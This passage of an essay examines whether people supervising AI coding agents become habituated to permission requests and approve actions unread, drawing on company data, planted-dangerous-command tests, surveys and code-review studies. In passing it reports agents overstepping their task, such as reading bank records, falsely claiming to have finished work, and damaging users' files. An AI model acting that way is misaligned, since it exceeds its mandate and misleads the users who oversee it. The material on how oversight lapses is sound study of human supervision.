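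The rise in automatic approval looks like habituation. Users see hundreds of harmless requests, stop finding them worth reading and switch them off. Anthropic interprets the rise as a change in how people supervise. In its account, new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring".

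Some of the extra interruptions would follow from the change of setting alone, because a user who gets no requests can't stop the agent by refusing one. Suppose that this were the whole explanation, that each setting had its own fixed rate of interruption, and that sessions all had the same number of turns. Users would then have to interrupt 1% of turns with the requests on and 21% with them off:

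new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. They may watch more closely or give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

More interruptions per turn could still mean less supervision per action if each turn contains more actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, each instruction led to about 5 actions for novices at the task and about 12 for experts. If turns grew by as much with experience of the tool, interruptions would fall from 1 in 100 actions (5% / 5) to 1 in 133 (9% / 12). This shows only that such a fall is possible, because expertise in a task isn't the same as months of experience with the tool.

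The reasons for interrupting also leave it unclear how closely users follow an agent's work. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that people were following the work. But 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and a user can notice that an agent is taking too long without reading anything it does.

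The study of expertise gives the favourable reading some support. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts' sessions had longer chains of actions and succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. So the people best able to judge the work handed over more of it, which is hard to attribute to carelessness. However, a session counted as successful if the user got what she wanted, even if the agent did something harmful along the way.

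Interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so at least part of the decline was probably warranted.

The comparison between new and experienced users has the same weakness as the Volvo trial, in which drivers who disliked Pilot Assist stopped using it. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so these were unusually heavy users who may have wanted automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some people may have wanted fewer requests on their first day but taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to "a steady accumulation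 of trust", but its logs record only that users relied on the agent, not whether they trusted it or were tired of clicking.

### The dangerous command

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for upcoming work.

Someone who read every request would still approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same group of users will object when they think it's worthwhile. A plan determines what the agent will build, while most single commands don't matter much. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, rather than because they caught a mistake.

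Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and at some point in each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

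The testers had no stake in the code, so by Moray and Inagaki's rule they had little reason to check it. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. People working on their own projects might well do better, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of habituation than it seems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if the decline is real, it happened within one session and, like the vigilance decrement, might disappear after a night's sleep, whereas the first premise concerns weeks and months. The 17% is perhaps more troubling, because it means five out of six people approved the command near the start, before they had much time to get used to the requests.

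Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar check as a routine safeguard, in which organisations plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. A company could measure habituation properly by running this check in its employees' real projects, with their agreement, in the first week and again in the tenth, which a carmaker can't do with drivers on a public road.

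Anthropic gave this weak human review as a reason for making automated approval the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, decides on most actions. In October the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes actions themselves, such as changes to a business's live systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, and says that business customers who adopted the new mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

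This sequence resembles Google's trial with its own staff, where poor supervision also became the argument for removing the supervisor. The on-ramp hypothesis instead attributes the removal to users' trust. Users had already been moving toward less supervision, however. By June, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule allowing some commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. This behavior probably made the new default easier to introduce. But the default also applied to people who had never touched the setting, so the change did not depend on each user's acceptance.

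### What independent researchers found

Companies that sell agents benefit when people supervise the agents less, so independent evidence matters. Most of that evidence is self-reported by developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent.

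These people were selective about what they checked. When an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% checked the request more closely, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. Lee and See would call this specificity. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

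Wu and colleagues' findings are less reassuring. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not add safeguards to compensate. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure people or cause other serious harm reported more unexamined approvals than other developers did.

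Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. They surveyed developers only once, so the results can't show whether anyone's habits had changed.

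People also approve actions they shouldn't before they have used an agent for long. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that a person explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Eighteen actions leave little time to habituate, and many of these requests may just have looked helpful.

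Only a few researchers have followed the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests, written by 400 people between January and July 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

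Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing trust in good code, because people whose trust was only becoming more accurate would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong. Better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure whether their code had improved.

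A follow-up using the same data weakens the case further. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but four measures of the comments' quality, including how specific they were and whether they asked for action, showed no steady decline.

Survey findings on caution and trust are also mixed. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, one participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. Others said that checking now took them longer, and people who answered both times had on the whole shifted towards verification. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that heavier users trusted the tools somewhat more and were more willing to take risks, but were no less worried about relying too much on AI.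 As with Tesla owners, people who trusted the tools from the start may simply use them more.

Researchers have studied ordinary chatbots less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) finds no direct test of whether trust reduces checking in everyday conversations with them. Looking up a fact takes seconds, so some people may do it out of habit, however much they trust the chatbot.

### Where the comparison with cars holds and fails

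When an agent asks for permission, it waits as long as its user needs to look up an unfamiliar command or ask a colleague. She loses much of that advantage once she switches off the requests. A command can delete a folder before anyone has read it, so she may have even less time to react than a driver whose car is drifting out of its lane.

Most mistakes in code are easy to undo, because programmers keep earlier versions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents that its customers had built were irreversible. Over a whole session, that can add up. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each. If 0.8% of those 40 actions were irreversible, the share of sessions with at least one would be:

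1 − 0.992⁴⁰ ≈ 27%

The share for coding may be much lower, since the 0.8% includes things like emails to customers. Most irreversible actions do no harm, but some do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is.

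A programmer, unlike a driver, can also check the work afterward, by running tests or reading the changes, and 52.3% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they did. This later check is the best reason to think that approving actions unread matters less than looking away from the road. But it can miss some actions, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with the amount that agents write.

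Most users still encounter errors in agents' code. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Frequent, visible mistakes seem to have kept early Autopilot drivers watchful, and they may do the same for people who review code. Dangerous commands are much rarer. If one request for approval in 10,000 were dangerous, a developer who answered 50 a day would see one about every 200 working days. She could learn quite accurately how far to trust the agent's code while learning almost nothing about how far to trust its commands. That may be why so many developers who review code carefully approve actions without looking closely.

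Like Teslas, AI agents change with each software update. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks doubled in about four months, so a user's experience quickly goes out of date and can lead her to trust the agent too little or too much. Anthropic argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, and a developer who still checks everything she checked in early 2025 may be wasting her time. Another developer, who has concluded from a year of small bug fixes that the agent is safe, may now let it work unsupervised on her company's live database, where she has never seen how it behaves.
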